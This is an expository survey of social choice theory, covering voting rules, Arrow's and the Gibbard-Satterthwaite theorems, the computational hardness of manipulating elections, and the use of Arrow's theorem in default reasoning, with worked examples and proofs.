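# How social choice theory entered computer science and the debate on AI alignment

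## Voting rules and the impossibility theorems

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' preferences or judgements into one decision. Economists, mathematicians and political scientists built most of the modern theory after 1951. Computer scientists began working on it in about 1988, at first to study how much calculation a voting rule requires. By 2026, researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want) were using it to ask whose preferences a system should follow when people disagree.

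### One profile, several winners

An election has alternatives, which are the options on offer, and voters who rank them. The list of every voter's ranking is a profile. A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns a winner, a set of tied winners or a collective ranking. To show how much hangs on the choice of rule, Brandt, Conitzer and colleagues (2016), in *Introduction to Computational Social Choice*, use a profile of eleven voters and three candidates:

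| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Peter | Paul | James |
| 3 | Paul | James | Peter |
| 2 | Paul | Peter | James |
| 2 | James | Peter | Paul |

Plurality counts only first places, so Paul wins with five votes against four for Peter and two for James. The Borda count uses the whole ballot, giving an alternative one point each time a voter ranks another alternative below it. Paul gets 4 points from the first group of voters, 6 from the second, 4 from the third and none from the last, for a total of 14, against 12 for Peter and 7 for James.

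But six of the eleven voters rank Peter above Paul, and six rank Peter above James. Peter is therefore the Condorcet winner, the alternative that beats every other one in head-to-head majority contests, and neither plurality nor Borda elects him. The Copeland rule does elect him, because it scores each alternative by its wins minus its losses in these contests, which gives Peter 2, Paul 0 and James −2.

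Brandt and colleagues think there is arguably a very strong case against any rule that does not elect Peter here. But Paul wins under the Borda count, and an equivalent version of it in *Introduction to the Theory of Voting* (Zwicker 2016) shows the case for him. Adding up each candidate's margins of victory and subtracting the margins of defeat ranks the candidates in the same order as Borda points. Peter wins both his contests by a single vote, for a total of 2. Paul loses to Peter by one vote but beats James by seven (nine voters to two), for a total of 6. Unlike Copeland, Borda takes the size of a majority into account, and people who disagree about Peter and Paul mostly disagree about whether a rule should do so.

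Suppose two more voters join, both with the ranking James, Peter, Paul. Peter still beats Paul, by 8 to 5, and Paul still beats James, by 9 to 4, but James now beats Peter, by 7 to 6. The majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whoever wins, a majority would prefer a specific other candidate. All three Copeland scores are now 0. The Borda count does produce a result, but Peter and Paul tie for first with 14 points, ahead of James with 11.

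### Arrow's theorem

One could take the cycle as a defect of majority voting and go looking for a better rule. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the search cannot succeed, at least on the terms he set. He published the result first in *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) and then at length in a book of 1951. Rather than examine rules one at a time, he wrote down conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them. In the form now standard, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out, the conditions are these:

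- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the alternatives, perhaps with ties. It must be transitive, so that if a is at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, then a is at least as high as c.
- Unanimity (the Pareto condition): if everyone prefers a to b, the collective ranking puts a above b.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of a and b depends only on how individuals rank a against b.
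- No dictator: there is no single person whose every strict preference becomes the group's preference, whatever the others want.

With three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters, no rule meets all five. With two alternatives, ordinary majority voting meets them all.

Each familiar rule fails a specific condition. Majority comparison respects unanimity and independence, but it does not produce an ordering in the thirteen-voter profile. The Borda count always produces an ordering but violates independence. Suppose that in the same profile, one of the four voters who like Peter best moves Paul from second place to last. Paul drops to 13 points and James rises to 12, so Peter, who was tied with Paul at 14, now leads alone. The group's ranking of Peter and Paul has changed even though no voter has changed which of the two they prefer.

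The proof finds a group of voters that can settle a comparison, then shrinks the group. A group is decisive for a over b if the collective ranking puts a above b whenever all the group's members do. Unanimity makes the whole electorate decisive for every pair. Brandt and colleagues get from the whole electorate to a single voter in two steps.

In the first step, power over one pair spreads to all pairs. Suppose a group gets its way on a over b even when everyone outside it ranks b over a. Take two further alternatives, x and y, and a profile in which the members rank x, a, b, y in that order. The outsiders put x above a, b above a and b above y, and may rank x against y however they like. The group gets a above b. Unanimity puts x above a and b above y, and transitivity then puts x above y. The outsiders' opinion of x against y played no part in this, and by independence no other opinion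 can matter to that comparison. So the group settles x against y in every profile. (Small variations of the argument cover pairs that overlap with a and b.)

The second step splits a decisive group of two or more people into two parts and assigns preferences that form a Condorcet cycle. The first part ranks the options a, b, c from best to worst, the second ranks them b, c, a, and everyone outside the group ranks them c, a, b. Both parts prefer b to c, so b comes out above c. Only the first part prefers a to c, so if a comes out above c, the first part has prevailed against everyone else and, by the spreading step, is decisive for every pair. If a does not come out above c, then b must be above a, because b is above c. Only the second part prefers b to a, so the second part is decisive. Either way, the decisive group gets smaller, and repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who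 is a dictator.

The theorem concerns what a voting rule can guarantee over all profiles, so individual elections can still be free of paradox. In the eleven-voter profile, the majority contests give the ranking Peter, Paul, James, with no cycle. Cycles never arise if the voters' preferences have enough structure. The best-known structure is single-peakedness, where the alternatives lie along a line, such as left to right in politics, and each voter likes them less the further they are in either direction from a favourite point. With an odd number of such voters, majority comparison always produces an ordering, as Aziz, Brandt and colleagues (2019) recount in *Computational Social Choice*. Peter, Paul and James do not fit on any such line, because the one in the middle could never be anyone's last choice, and each of the three is last on somebody's ballot.

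Giving up one of the other conditions is harder than it looks. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that relaxing social ordering to require transitivity only of strict preferences, and not of ties, still allows only oligarchies. In an oligarchy, some group decides whenever its members agree, and each member has a veto.

Independence is the condition with the weakest defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising that so little has been written to justify it. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that the word "irrelevant" is misleading. In the American presidential election of 2000, independence would forbid a rule to use voters' opinions of Ralph Nader when ranking Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot and his place on it carried information about how much people liked the other two. The best argument for independence is practical, since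 a rule that takes third candidates into account gives voters a reason to lie about them.

### Rankings and measured utilities

Arrow's rules use only ordinal information, which is how each person ranks the alternatives. Cardinal information gives each alternative a utility number, and the differences between the numbers show how strongly a person prefers one alternative to another. Arrow left out cardinal information because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's.

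Suppose the six voters who prefer Peter to Paul would each be 1 unit better off with Peter, and the other five would each be 3 units better off with Paul. Adding up the gains favours Paul, by 15 to 6. But if nothing fixes one person's unit against another's, it is just as legitimate to multiply the first six voters' numbers by five, which puts Peter ahead by 30 to 15. Amartya Sen, who in 1970 rebuilt Arrow's framework to take utilities as inputs, proved that the impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities unless they can be compared between people. If gains and losses are comparable, a rule can add them up, as utilitarians want. John Harsanyi had argued for doing so in 1955. He showed that if individuals and society all follow the standard axioms for choice under risk, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social utility must be a weighted sum of individual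 utilities. If levels of welfare are comparable, a rule can instead favour whoever is worst off. Both kinds of rule meet Arrow's conditions once these are restated for utilities, though the second requires some care over ties. Both also need a common scale for comparing people, which ballots cannot supply.

Grades are a less demanding compromise. Voters mark each alternative "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", and the rule orders the alternatives by their median grade. This meets versions of all Arrow's conditions restated for grades, because the grade a voter gives one alternative does not depend on which others are available. In a 2012 interview, Arrow accepted that his framework had left out this possibility. The method works only to the extent that voters mean the same thing by "good". If their thresholds for awarding a grade can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings,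 and a closely related impossibility result applies.

### Strategic voting

The voter who moved Paul from second place to last may have done so without thinking any worse of him. In that case, if ties are broken in alphabetical order, an honest ballot would have elected Paul, but by ranking him last the voter gets Peter, whom they prefer. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever gain by reporting false preferences.

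Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, proved that no reasonable voting rule is strategy-proof. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (Conitzer and Walsh, 2016) states the theorem for rules that accept all profiles over three or more alternatives and always return exactly one winner. Every such rule has at least one of three properties: it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed voter's favourite always wins; some alternative cannot win under any profile; or some voter can gain by lying under some profile. Few electorates would accept either of the first two properties, which leaves rules that voters can sometimes manipulate by lying.

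Changing the form of the ballot does not prevent strategic voting. Gibbard derived his result on voting from a broader theorem about games in which the players may have any set of moves. It shows that only trivial games guarantee every player, whatever their preferences, a move that is best regardless of what the others do. Voting by grades therefore avoids Arrow's theorem but is still subject to this one. Choosing the winner partly at random helps a little. In 1977 Gibbard showed that the strategy-proof rules of this kind are all lotteries over rules in which either only one voter's ballot matters or only two alternatives can win. For example, drawing one ballot at random and electing its first choice is strategy-proof, but many electorates would find it hard to accept.

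Conitzer and Walsh argue that tactical voting can be a problem even though it often means only abandoning a candidate who seems hopeless. If everyone expects an alternative to do badly, everyone may desert it even though most people like it, and because the ballots are insincere, nobody finds out afterwards. Tactical voting also favours well-informed voters and takes effort that would be better spent elsewhere.

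### Hard problems

The theorem guarantees that in some profile a voter can gain by lying, but it doesn't establish how hard such a lie is to find. In 1989, John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proposed that this difficulty could protect an election. They measured it using computational complexity theory, which studies how the effort of solving a problem grows with the size of the input.

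A method runs in polynomial time if, for an input of size n, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Computer scientists treat a problem as tractable if it has such a method, as adding up Borda points does. Trying out every possible ballot is not a polynomial method, because twenty candidates already allow more than two quintillion rankings. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not it can be found quickly. One example is whether a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once, since a given route is easy to check even though finding one may be hard. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every other problem in NP. The round-trip problem is NP-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete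 problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, so an NP-complete problem can still be easy on most instances that arise in practice.

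## Computational hardness as a defence against strategic voting

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick, operations researchers at Georgia Tech, treated vote-tallying procedures as algorithms. An organiser wants a rule that is quick to tally but makes it slow for voters to work out how to gain by voting insincerely. The researchers found that some respectable rules are impossibly slow to tally, and that a tie-break familiar to chess players meets both requirements.

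### Rules under which it is hard to tell who won

Charles Dodgson, the mathematician who wrote children's books as Lewis Carroll, proposed a rule in 1876 for elections without a Condorcet winner. A candidate's Dodgson score is the smallest number of swaps between adjacent candidates on the voters' ballots that would make that candidate a Condorcet winner. The candidate with the lowest score wins. In the thirteen-voter cycle of Peter, Paul and James, Peter loses only to James, by 7 to 6, and a single swap on a ballot that ranks James directly above Peter reverses that result. Paul would need two swaps and James three, so Peter wins.

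With three candidates, this takes minutes. With many, each upward move on a ballot takes some number of swaps and overtakes particular rivals, and the task is to find the moves that overtake every rival often enough with the fewest swaps in total. In *Voting schemes for which it can be difficult to tell who won*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989) proved that deciding whether a given candidate has won is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). Bartholdi points out on Georgia Tech's web page *Voting and social choice* that a winner's term of office might therefore end before anyone had established who the winner was.

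Deciding the winner under Dodgson's rule is probably even harder than the NP-complete problems. A list of swaps is enough to prove that Peter's score is at most 1, but proving that he has won also requires showing that nobody else has a lower score, and no short list is known to do that. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) recounts that in 1997 Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe proved the problem "complete" for a class called parallel access to NP, which means that it is one of the hardest problems in the class. The class contains the problems that a polynomial-time method could solve if it could submit one batch of NP questions and receive all the answers together. For Dodgson's rule, the questions are whether each candidate's score is at most 0, at most 1, at most 2 and so on.

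Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that a rule John Kemeny published in 1959 has the same complexity. Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that disagrees least with the ballots, counting one disagreement each time a voter ranks a pair of candidates the other way round. In the thirteen-voter profile, it selects Peter, Paul, James, with 16 disagreements. This ranking overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, which prefers James to Peter.

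In 1978, Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick showed that Kemeny's rule is the only rule of its kind that treats all candidates alike, respects Condorcet winners and is consistent. Consistency means that if two groups of voters separately arrive at the same ranking, the combined electorate arrives at it too. If these conditions define fairness, every fair rule is intractable in the worst case, because Kemeny's rule is. Bartholdi and colleagues called results of this type "impracticality theorems", by analogy with Arrow's impossibility theorem.

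French mathematicians were studying the same minimisation under the name "median orders". Jean-Pierre Barthélemy and Bernard Monjardet wrote about it in 1981, and Olivier Hudry examined its complexity in his 1989 doctoral thesis in Paris. The Georgia Tech researchers cited the 1981 article, thanked Barthélemy for discussions and presented their work on manipulation at Marseille-Luminy in April 1988.

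Both rules are still usable on a small scale. If the number of candidates is fixed, a Dodgson winner can be found in polynomial time, and a simple shortcut finds the right one in nearly all random elections where voters greatly outnumber candidates. But an organiser who wants a guaranteed result by the next morning needs another rule.

### A quick way to find a profitable lie

In their work on strategic voting, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, began with bad news. They imagined one manipulator who knows everyone else's ballot and wants a particular candidate to win. Under most familiar rules, that voter can find a suitable ballot, or learn that none exists, by a greedy method:

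1. Put the favoured candidate first.
2. For the next free place, look for any remaining candidate who could stand there without stopping the favourite from winning. If there is one, write that candidate in. If there is none, give up.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full.

Suppose five voters have cast the Borda ballots acbd, abcd, cabd, bacd and dcab, each listing four candidates from best to worst. A sixth voter, whose true ranking is cabd, wants c to win outright. The greedy method puts c first, which brings c to 12 points. Second place is worth 2 points and would bring a to 13, so the method puts b there instead. Third place is worth 1 point and would bring a level with c, so d goes third and a last.

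| | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points from the other five voters | 11 | 7 | 9 | 3 | |
| Total with the honest ballot cabd | 13 | 8 | 12 | 3 | a |
| Total with the greedy ballot cbda | 11 | 9 | 12 | 4 | c |

The method looks only one place ahead, but under these rules it always finds a ballot that works if one exists. This is because a candidate's score depends only on which candidates the manipulator ranks lower, and it cannot fall when that set grows. When a candidate takes the next free place, everyone not yet on the ballot will end up lower, so the candidate's final score is already known.

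The method cannot get stuck if a winning ballot exists. Suppose it did, and let u be the candidate whom the winning ballot ranks highest among those not yet placed. On that ballot, u stands above all the other unplaced candidates, and perhaps above some more. In the next free place on the greedy ballot, u would stand above only the other unplaced candidates, so u would score no more than on the winning ballot. The favourite, at the top of the greedy ballot, scores no less. Since u does not prevent the favourite from winning on the winning ballot, u would not do so here either, and the method could have placed u next.

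Plurality, Borda and Copeland all meet the condition. Under Copeland, for example, the contests a candidate wins depend only on whom voters rank below that candidate, not on how they order the others among themselves. The greedy method also defeats mixtures of such rules. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of a score made up of one third of the Borda count, one fifth of the Copeland score and two sevenths of another rule's score.

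When lying is this easy, many people may do it at once. Faliszewski and Procaccia (2010), in *AI's War on Manipulation*, invent a Borda election with 209 voters and three options, B, L and U. If everyone is honest, B beats L by 307 points to 306, and U, which hardly anyone wants, gets 14. But if the 104 supporters of L and the 98 supporters of B all move their favourite's main rival to last place, U rises to second on those 202 ballots and wins with 216 points, against 208 for L and 203 for B.

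### The chess tie-break

Players in a round-robin chess tournament often finish with equal scores. Organizers can break the tie by adding up the scores of the opponents each player has beaten, so that a win over a strong player is worth more. The World Chess Federation and the United States Chess Federation used this tie-break or close variants of it. The corresponding voting rule is called second-order Copeland. The candidate with the highest Copeland score wins, and a tie goes to the candidate whose defeated rivals have the largest total of Copeland scores.

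The tally is still quick, and the rule elects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists. But the greedy method no longer works, because a candidate's tie-break score now depends on how the other candidates do against each other. Placing one's favourite at the top can also improve a rival's score. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a successful ballot is NP-complete by encoding a logic puzzle as an election.

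The puzzle is a version of satisfiability. It consists of variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z". Each clause contains three variables, and each variable occurs in four clauses. The task is to decide whether some choice of truth values makes every clause true. This problem is NP-complete, so if every instance of it can be rewritten as a question about manipulating an election, manipulation must be at least as hard.

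They first rewrote it as a question about a tournament with one round to go. For each variable x there are two players, X and not-X, who have yet to play each other. All other games are over. Each clause also has a rival player, who has beaten exactly three of the variable players, the ones the clause mentions. For example, the rival for "x or y or not z" has beaten X, Y and not-Z.

The question is whether another player, c, wins. The proof adds many extra players, with results chosen so that c and all the clause rivals tie for first place on the ordinary score, whatever happens in the last round. On the tie-break, c's total is already fixed and each rival trails by exactly 3 points. A rival gains a point whenever a player they have beaten wins in the last round. The rival for "x or y or not z" therefore catches up with c only if X, Y and not-Z all win.

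Each remaining game sets the truth value of one variable. If X loses, x is true, and if not-X loses, x is false. A rival fails to catch up if at least one of the three players they have beaten loses, meaning that at least one part of the corresponding clause is true. So c wins outright exactly when the results of the last round make all the clauses true. Anyone who could always tell quickly whether c can still win could also solve the puzzle quickly.

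The proof then turns any pattern of tournament results among n candidates into an election with n(n − 1) ballots, in which each finished game becomes a head-to-head majority of two votes and each unplayed game becomes a tie. A single extra voter cannot overturn a majority of two but does decide every tie. Since no candidate is in more than one tie, the voter can settle each one freely by choosing which of the two candidates to rank higher. Finding a ballot that elects c therefore means finding truth values that satisfy every clause.

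The hardness comes entirely from the tie-break, a limitation Conitzer and Sandholm pointed out in *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard* (2003). It gives no protection when the Copeland winner leads by a safe margin, but a single voter cannot change the result in that case.

### Single transferable vote and changes to the election itself

In 1991, Bartholdi and James Orlin extended the result to the single transferable vote (STV), a rule with far more political importance. When STV fills one seat, the candidate with the fewest first places drops out, each of that candidate's ballots passes to the next name on it, and this repeats until someone has a majority. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, lists parliamentary elections, the General Synod of the Church of England and the Academy Awards among its uses. Bartholdi and Orlin proved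 that determining whether a single voter can cast a ballot that elects a favoured candidate is NP-complete.

A small example shows how the greedy method fails under STV at its first step, which is to rank the preferred candidate first. Nine voters rank a first, six rank b first and a second, and six rank c first and b second. If b and c tie for last place, c is eliminated. One more voter prefers a. If that voter ranks a first, b and c tie on six votes, c is eliminated, its six ballots pass to b, and b beats a by 12 to 10. If the voter ranks c first instead, b is eliminated, its six ballots pass to a, and a beats c by 15 to 7. The voter can therefore elect a only by ranking another candidate first. With many candidates, every change in the order of elimination affects all the later rounds, so a manipulator may have to check a great many possible elimination orders.

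In 1992 Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick turned from the voters to the organiser. They called it control when someone changes the result by changing who stands or who votes, and they compared plurality with a strict Condorcet rule, which elects a Condorcet winner or nobody. Faliszewski and colleagues give their findings for an organiser who wants to make one candidate the sole winner:

| What the organiser does | Plurality | Condorcet |
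|---|---|---|
| Adds candidates | NP-complete | never works |
| Removes candidates | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| Adds voters | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Removes voters | polynomial time | NP-complete |

Adding voters under plurality is easy because the organiser need only bring in people who rank the favourite first. Under the Condorcet rule, each new ballot can help the favourite against some opponents and hurt against others, so the organiser has to find the right combination. New candidates cannot help under the Condorcet rule, because someone who already loses a head-to-head contest will still lose it. Plurality is open to spoiler candidates, but when there are many possible spoilers it can be hard to work out which ones to recruit. Hardness could therefore at best help in choosing a rule against a particular threat, since neither rule withstands all four threats.

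### Small elections and weighted votes

Bartholdi and colleagues ended their paper on manipulation with a list of objections to it. They rejected the objection that nobody ever knows all the other ballots, arguing that a defence should assume a well-informed attacker, but they conceded most of the others. They acknowledged that their theorem shows only that some elections are hard to manipulate, not how many, but noted that the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is also a worst-case result. Real elections might be too small, or people's preferences too regular, for the hardness to appear, and good shortcuts might exist. They compared the problem with cryptography, where a code should ideally be reliably hard to break, not just hard in the worst case, and said that complexity theory seemed unable to prove hardness of that kind.

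The objection about size is the simplest to confirm. With a fixed number of candidates, a single manipulator can try every ballot. In 2002, Conitzer and Sandholm's *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates* extended this to groups. If all votes count equally, it does not matter which member of a coalition casts which ballot, so the coalition only needs to consider how many of each kind to cast. A coalition of ten people ranking three candidates has 3,003 possibilities, which a computer can check in an instant.

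That argument depends on votes having equal weight. In a shareholders' meeting or a federal council, votes have different weights, so it matters who casts which ballot. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that deciding whether a coalition with weighted votes can elect a chosen candidate is NP-complete with only three candidates under Borda and STV, and with four under Copeland.

Their proof for Borda uses the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. The numbers add up to 2K, and each number k is represented by a coalition member whose vote has weight 6k. The coalition wants p to beat a and b. Outside it, 6K − 1 voters rank a, b, p and another 6K − 1 rank b, a, p, so a and b start with 18K − 3 points each and p with none. The coalition members all put p first, which gives p 24K points, so p wins only if a and b each gain at most 6K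 + 2 more. The coalition's second places are worth 12K points in all and must go to a or b in multiples of 6, so each has to receive exactly 6K. The coalition can therefore succeed only if its members can be split into two groups of equal weight, which amounts to solving the partition problem.

In 2005, Edith and Lane Hemaspaandra studied all voting rules that award a fixed number of points for each place on a ballot. They found that manipulation by a weighted coalition is easy if every place below the first earns the same number of points, as in plurality, and NP-complete otherwise, as in Borda.

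The partition problem is a poor foundation for security, though. Faliszewski and Procaccia point out that it is easy to solve unless the numbers are very large, and that close approximations are always available. The difficulty of manipulation also depends on the coalition's aim. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that if a coalition only wants to stop one candidate from winning under Borda or Copeland, its members can rank that candidate last and try each of the others in first place. If any manipulation works, one of these will. STV was the exception among the rules they examined, since stopping a candidate under it is NP-complete with four candidates.

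Designers can also add hardness to a rule deliberately. In *Universal Voting Protocol Tweaks to Make Manipulation Hard*, Conitzer and Sandholm proposed a preliminary round in which candidates meet in pairs and the loser of each pair drops out. The usual rule then chooses among the survivors. If the organiser announces the pairings before the vote, the preliminary round makes even plurality and Borda NP-hard for a single voter to manipulate. The proof again uses tied pairs to represent truth values. Drawing the pairings at random after the vote raises the difficulty further, to that of counting the solutions of a satisfiability problem. However, these results require the number of candidates to grow without limit, and they too concern only the worst case.

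### Typical elections

Preferences in real electorates have structure, which usually makes manipulation easier. Many of the hardness results disappear when preferences are single-peaked along some line. Under the veto rule, for example, each voter names one candidate to vote against. Walsh reports that manipulating this rule with a weighted coalition is NP-complete for unrestricted preferences but takes only polynomial time for single-peaked ones. STV remains hard for weighted coalitions to manipulate even when preferences are single-peaked. An organiser who knows that preferences are single-peaked can do better than rely on hardness, because electing the candidate at the median of the voters' favourite points is strategy-proof.

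Learning about elections in general requires some assumption about which profiles are likely. In 2007, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein tried to construct a distribution weighted towards difficult cases, reasoning that a method that succeeds on it should succeed on most plausible distributions. A greedy method succeeded on it with high probability for rules that award points according to a candidate's place on each ballot. Critics doubted whether this success implied much about other distributions.

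In their second result of the same year, which is easier to interpret, they considered an election with n honest voters whose ballots come from a random source. Under fairly general assumptions, the chance that a coalition can change the result tends to zero if the coalition grows more slowly than the square root of n, and to one if it grows faster. In the second case the coalition needs no clever calculation, because its members can put their candidate first and spread their last places evenly over the rivals. The square root of n is the typical size of chance differences, such as the gap between heads and tails in n coin tosses. With a million voters, it is a thousand. Lirong Xia and Conitzer proved a similar result for a large class of rules that includes Copeland and STV. Computation can therefore be an obstacle only for coalitions close to the threshold. Walsh found by experiment that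 under the veto rule the chance of success rises smoothly there, without the sudden jump that often marks the hard instances of other NP-complete problems.

In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm had looked for properties that make manipulation easy. They showed that a coalition can quickly find its best vote if the voting rule satisfies a mild monotonicity condition and the coalition can elect either of exactly two candidates. In their simulations, the second condition held in most of the elections that a coalition could affect, but they tested only a few distributions of votes and small numbers of candidates.

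In 2008 Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan analysed a voter who submits a random false ballot instead of working out which one would help. They assumed three candidates, a rule that treats all candidates alike, and voters whose rankings are independent and uniformly random. They showed that either the rule is close to a dictatorship, meaning that one voter's favourite almost always wins, or a random false ballot improves the result for some voter with a probability of at least a constant divided by the number of voters. In 2010 Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel obtained a similar result for any larger number of candidates, with a manipulator who picks four neighbouring candidates on the ballot and shuffles them.

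Faliszewski and Procaccia conclude from this that, for uniformly random votes, no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate. That goes a little further than the theorem, because a probability on the order of 1/n is small in a large electorate. The theorem therefore doesn't exclude a rule under which most of the lies that would help a voter are hard to find. It does exclude a rule comparable to a good cipher, under which a quick attack succeeds so rarely that it can be ignored. Real electorates also don't resemble a uniformly random one, in which every ranking is equally likely.

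Experiments can use more realistic votes. Walsh generated elections from uniform and correlated distributions, took others from real ballots, and ran search programs on them. For STV, a simple recursive search handled elections with hundreds of candidates in a reasonable time, either finding a successful strategic ballot or proving that there was none. For the veto rule with weighted coalitions, he managed to produce hard cases by making the votes highly correlated and the election closely balanced between outcomes. Adding a single voter whose preferences were not correlated with the others made these cases easy again.

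The Borda count has the widest gap between theory and practice. Two groups proved in 2011 that manipulation by two voters is NP-hard when all votes count equally, although the greedy method suffices for one voter. By then, Michael Zuckerman, Procaccia and Rosenschein had found a quick method that needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum, so a coalition that can recruit one extra member does not need to solve the problem exactly.

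### How much protection hardness gives

The evidence is against relying on computational hardness to prevent strategic voting. Researchers looking for practical methods of manipulation have usually found them, and the known hard cases are mostly constructed examples or near-ties. Faliszewski and Procaccia considered the question still open in 2010, because votes in politics and among software agents are far from uniformly random. But the kinds of structure studied so far, such as single-peaked preferences, tend to make manipulation easier.

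The hardness results also don't match how strategic voters behave. They concern a voter who knows every ballot and wants a method that succeeds whenever success is possible. People who desert a hopeless candidate, or rank a strong rival last on a Borda ballot, follow a rule of thumb based on an opinion poll, even though it sometimes fails. Not knowing the other ballots probably restrains them more than the difficulty of the calculation does. It can also make the calculation harder. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that when the problem is hard for a weighted coalition with full information, it is also hard for a single voter with an ordinary vote who has only probabilities for how the others will vote.

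A computational barrier would matter most for software agents, since they might well attempt the full calculation. They are also the voters best equipped to get past it because, as Conitzer and Sandholm observe, an expert needs to write a manipulation program only once, and any number of agents can then run copies.

A more promising approach is to choose rules under which strategic voting rarely benefits a voter. Green-Armytage (2011), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, used simulations to estimate how often eight rules are vulnerable to strategic voting, and found the single-winner form of STV the least vulnerable. STV is also the best-known rule that is NP-hard for one voter to manipulate, but his estimate does not depend on this hardness and would be the same for voters with unlimited computing power.

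## Arrow's theorem in default reasoning and belief merging

In the spring of 1988, while Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick were presenting their work on manipulation, the computer scientist Jon Doyle was applying social choice theory to a problem without human voters. He wanted to know how a reasoning program should choose between conflicting rules of thumb.

### Criteria as voters

Default reasoning means drawing conclusions that normally hold and withdrawing them if new information counts against them. Doyle (1988), in *On Universal Theories of Defaults*, gives two such rules: accountants are mild-mannered, and Hell's Angels are rough-mannered. A program given the facts that Bill is an accountant and Spike is a Hell's Angel can apply both rules. If it is then told that Spike is Bill's nickname, the rules give conflicting conclusions about the same person.

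Researchers had several formal theories of default reasoning by then, and some hoped to unify them. One popular criterion was to prefer the more specific rule. This works for penguins, where "penguins do not fly" should override "birds fly", but it doesn't settle Bill's case, because neither accountants nor Hell's Angels are a special case of the other. Doyle observed that combining conflicting rules has the same form as combining the preferences of voters who disagree, so Arrow's theorem gave reason to doubt that a universal theory existed. He also admitted that the analogy might fail. For example, a program can restore consistency by deleting some of its beliefs, but the equivalent in a group of people would be to exile or kill the dissenters.

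Doyle and Michael Wellman formalized the doubt as a theorem, first in a 1989 conference paper. The full version, *Impediments to Universal Preference-Based Default Theories* (1991), treats possible states of belief as the alternatives and criteria such as specificity as the voters. Each criterion ranks the states, and a voting rule combines the rankings into one. The program then believes whatever holds in all the highest-ranked states that fit what it knows.

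In one of their examples of a conflict, the program has to estimate the New York Mets' chance of winning a baseball game at home with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez in the team. Specificity favours the record of games that met all three conditions, but there may be so few of these that a broader record is more reliable.

With a third criterion, recency, the conflict can become a Condorcet cycle. Suppose the program can use the dozen home games with both players this season, ten seasons of home games, or all the games of the past month. Specificity ranks them in that order. Sample size puts the ten seasons first, the past month second and the dozen games last. Recency puts the past month first, the dozen games second and the ten seasons last. Two of the three criteria rank the dozen games above the ten seasons, two rank the ten seasons above the past month, and two rank the past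 month above the dozen games.

Each of Arrow's conditions has a counterpart:

| Arrow's condition | Counterpart for criteria | Doyle and Wellman's reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule accepts any criteria, including ones nobody has thought of yet | Designers cannot foresee every conflict |
| Social ordering | The result is transitive and compares any two states that some criterion compares | A program sometimes has to take a side |
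| Unanimity | If some criterion prefers one state to another and none prefers the reverse, so does the result | Overruling an uncontested preference would be hard to justify |
| Independence | The ranking of two states depends only on how the criteria rank those two | Ruling out an inferior state should not change the conclusions |
| No dictator | No criterion prevails in every case | Every known criterion has exceptions |

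The second row contains the main departure from Arrow. Criteria, unlike Arrow's voters, may leave some states uncompared, so Doyle and Wellman let the combined ranking leave two states uncompared, but only if no criterion compares them. They proved that no rule meets all the conditions if there are at least three states.

Even simple default rules can produce the awkward profiles on which Arrow's theorem relies. The two authors constructed six rules of the simplest kind ("conclude R unless something contradicts it") that together rank three groups of belief states in all six possible orders.

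### Ways out

The only rules that meet all the conditions except the ban on dictators are priority lists, in which the first criterion decides, the second breaks its ties, and so on. Several existing theories worked this way. Doyle and Wellman considered such lists too rigid, since all the lower criteria together cannot overrule the first, and a newly discovered criterion may force the designer to redo the list. Giving each criterion authority over its own subject doesn't help either, because even two limited authorities can conflict with unanimity, as Sen had shown in 1970.

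Another option is to leave conflicts unresolved, which is sometimes wise. Doyle describes a doctor who knows that a patient has one of several diseases, and that the treatment for each would be harmful if the patient had one of the others. The doctor should wait if the patient will probably recover anyway and the side effects are severe, but should guess if the patient will die without treatment. A program that never resolves conflicts could not guess. Doyle and Wellman also showed that if a rule does resolve conflicts within some set of states, it again has a dictator over that set.

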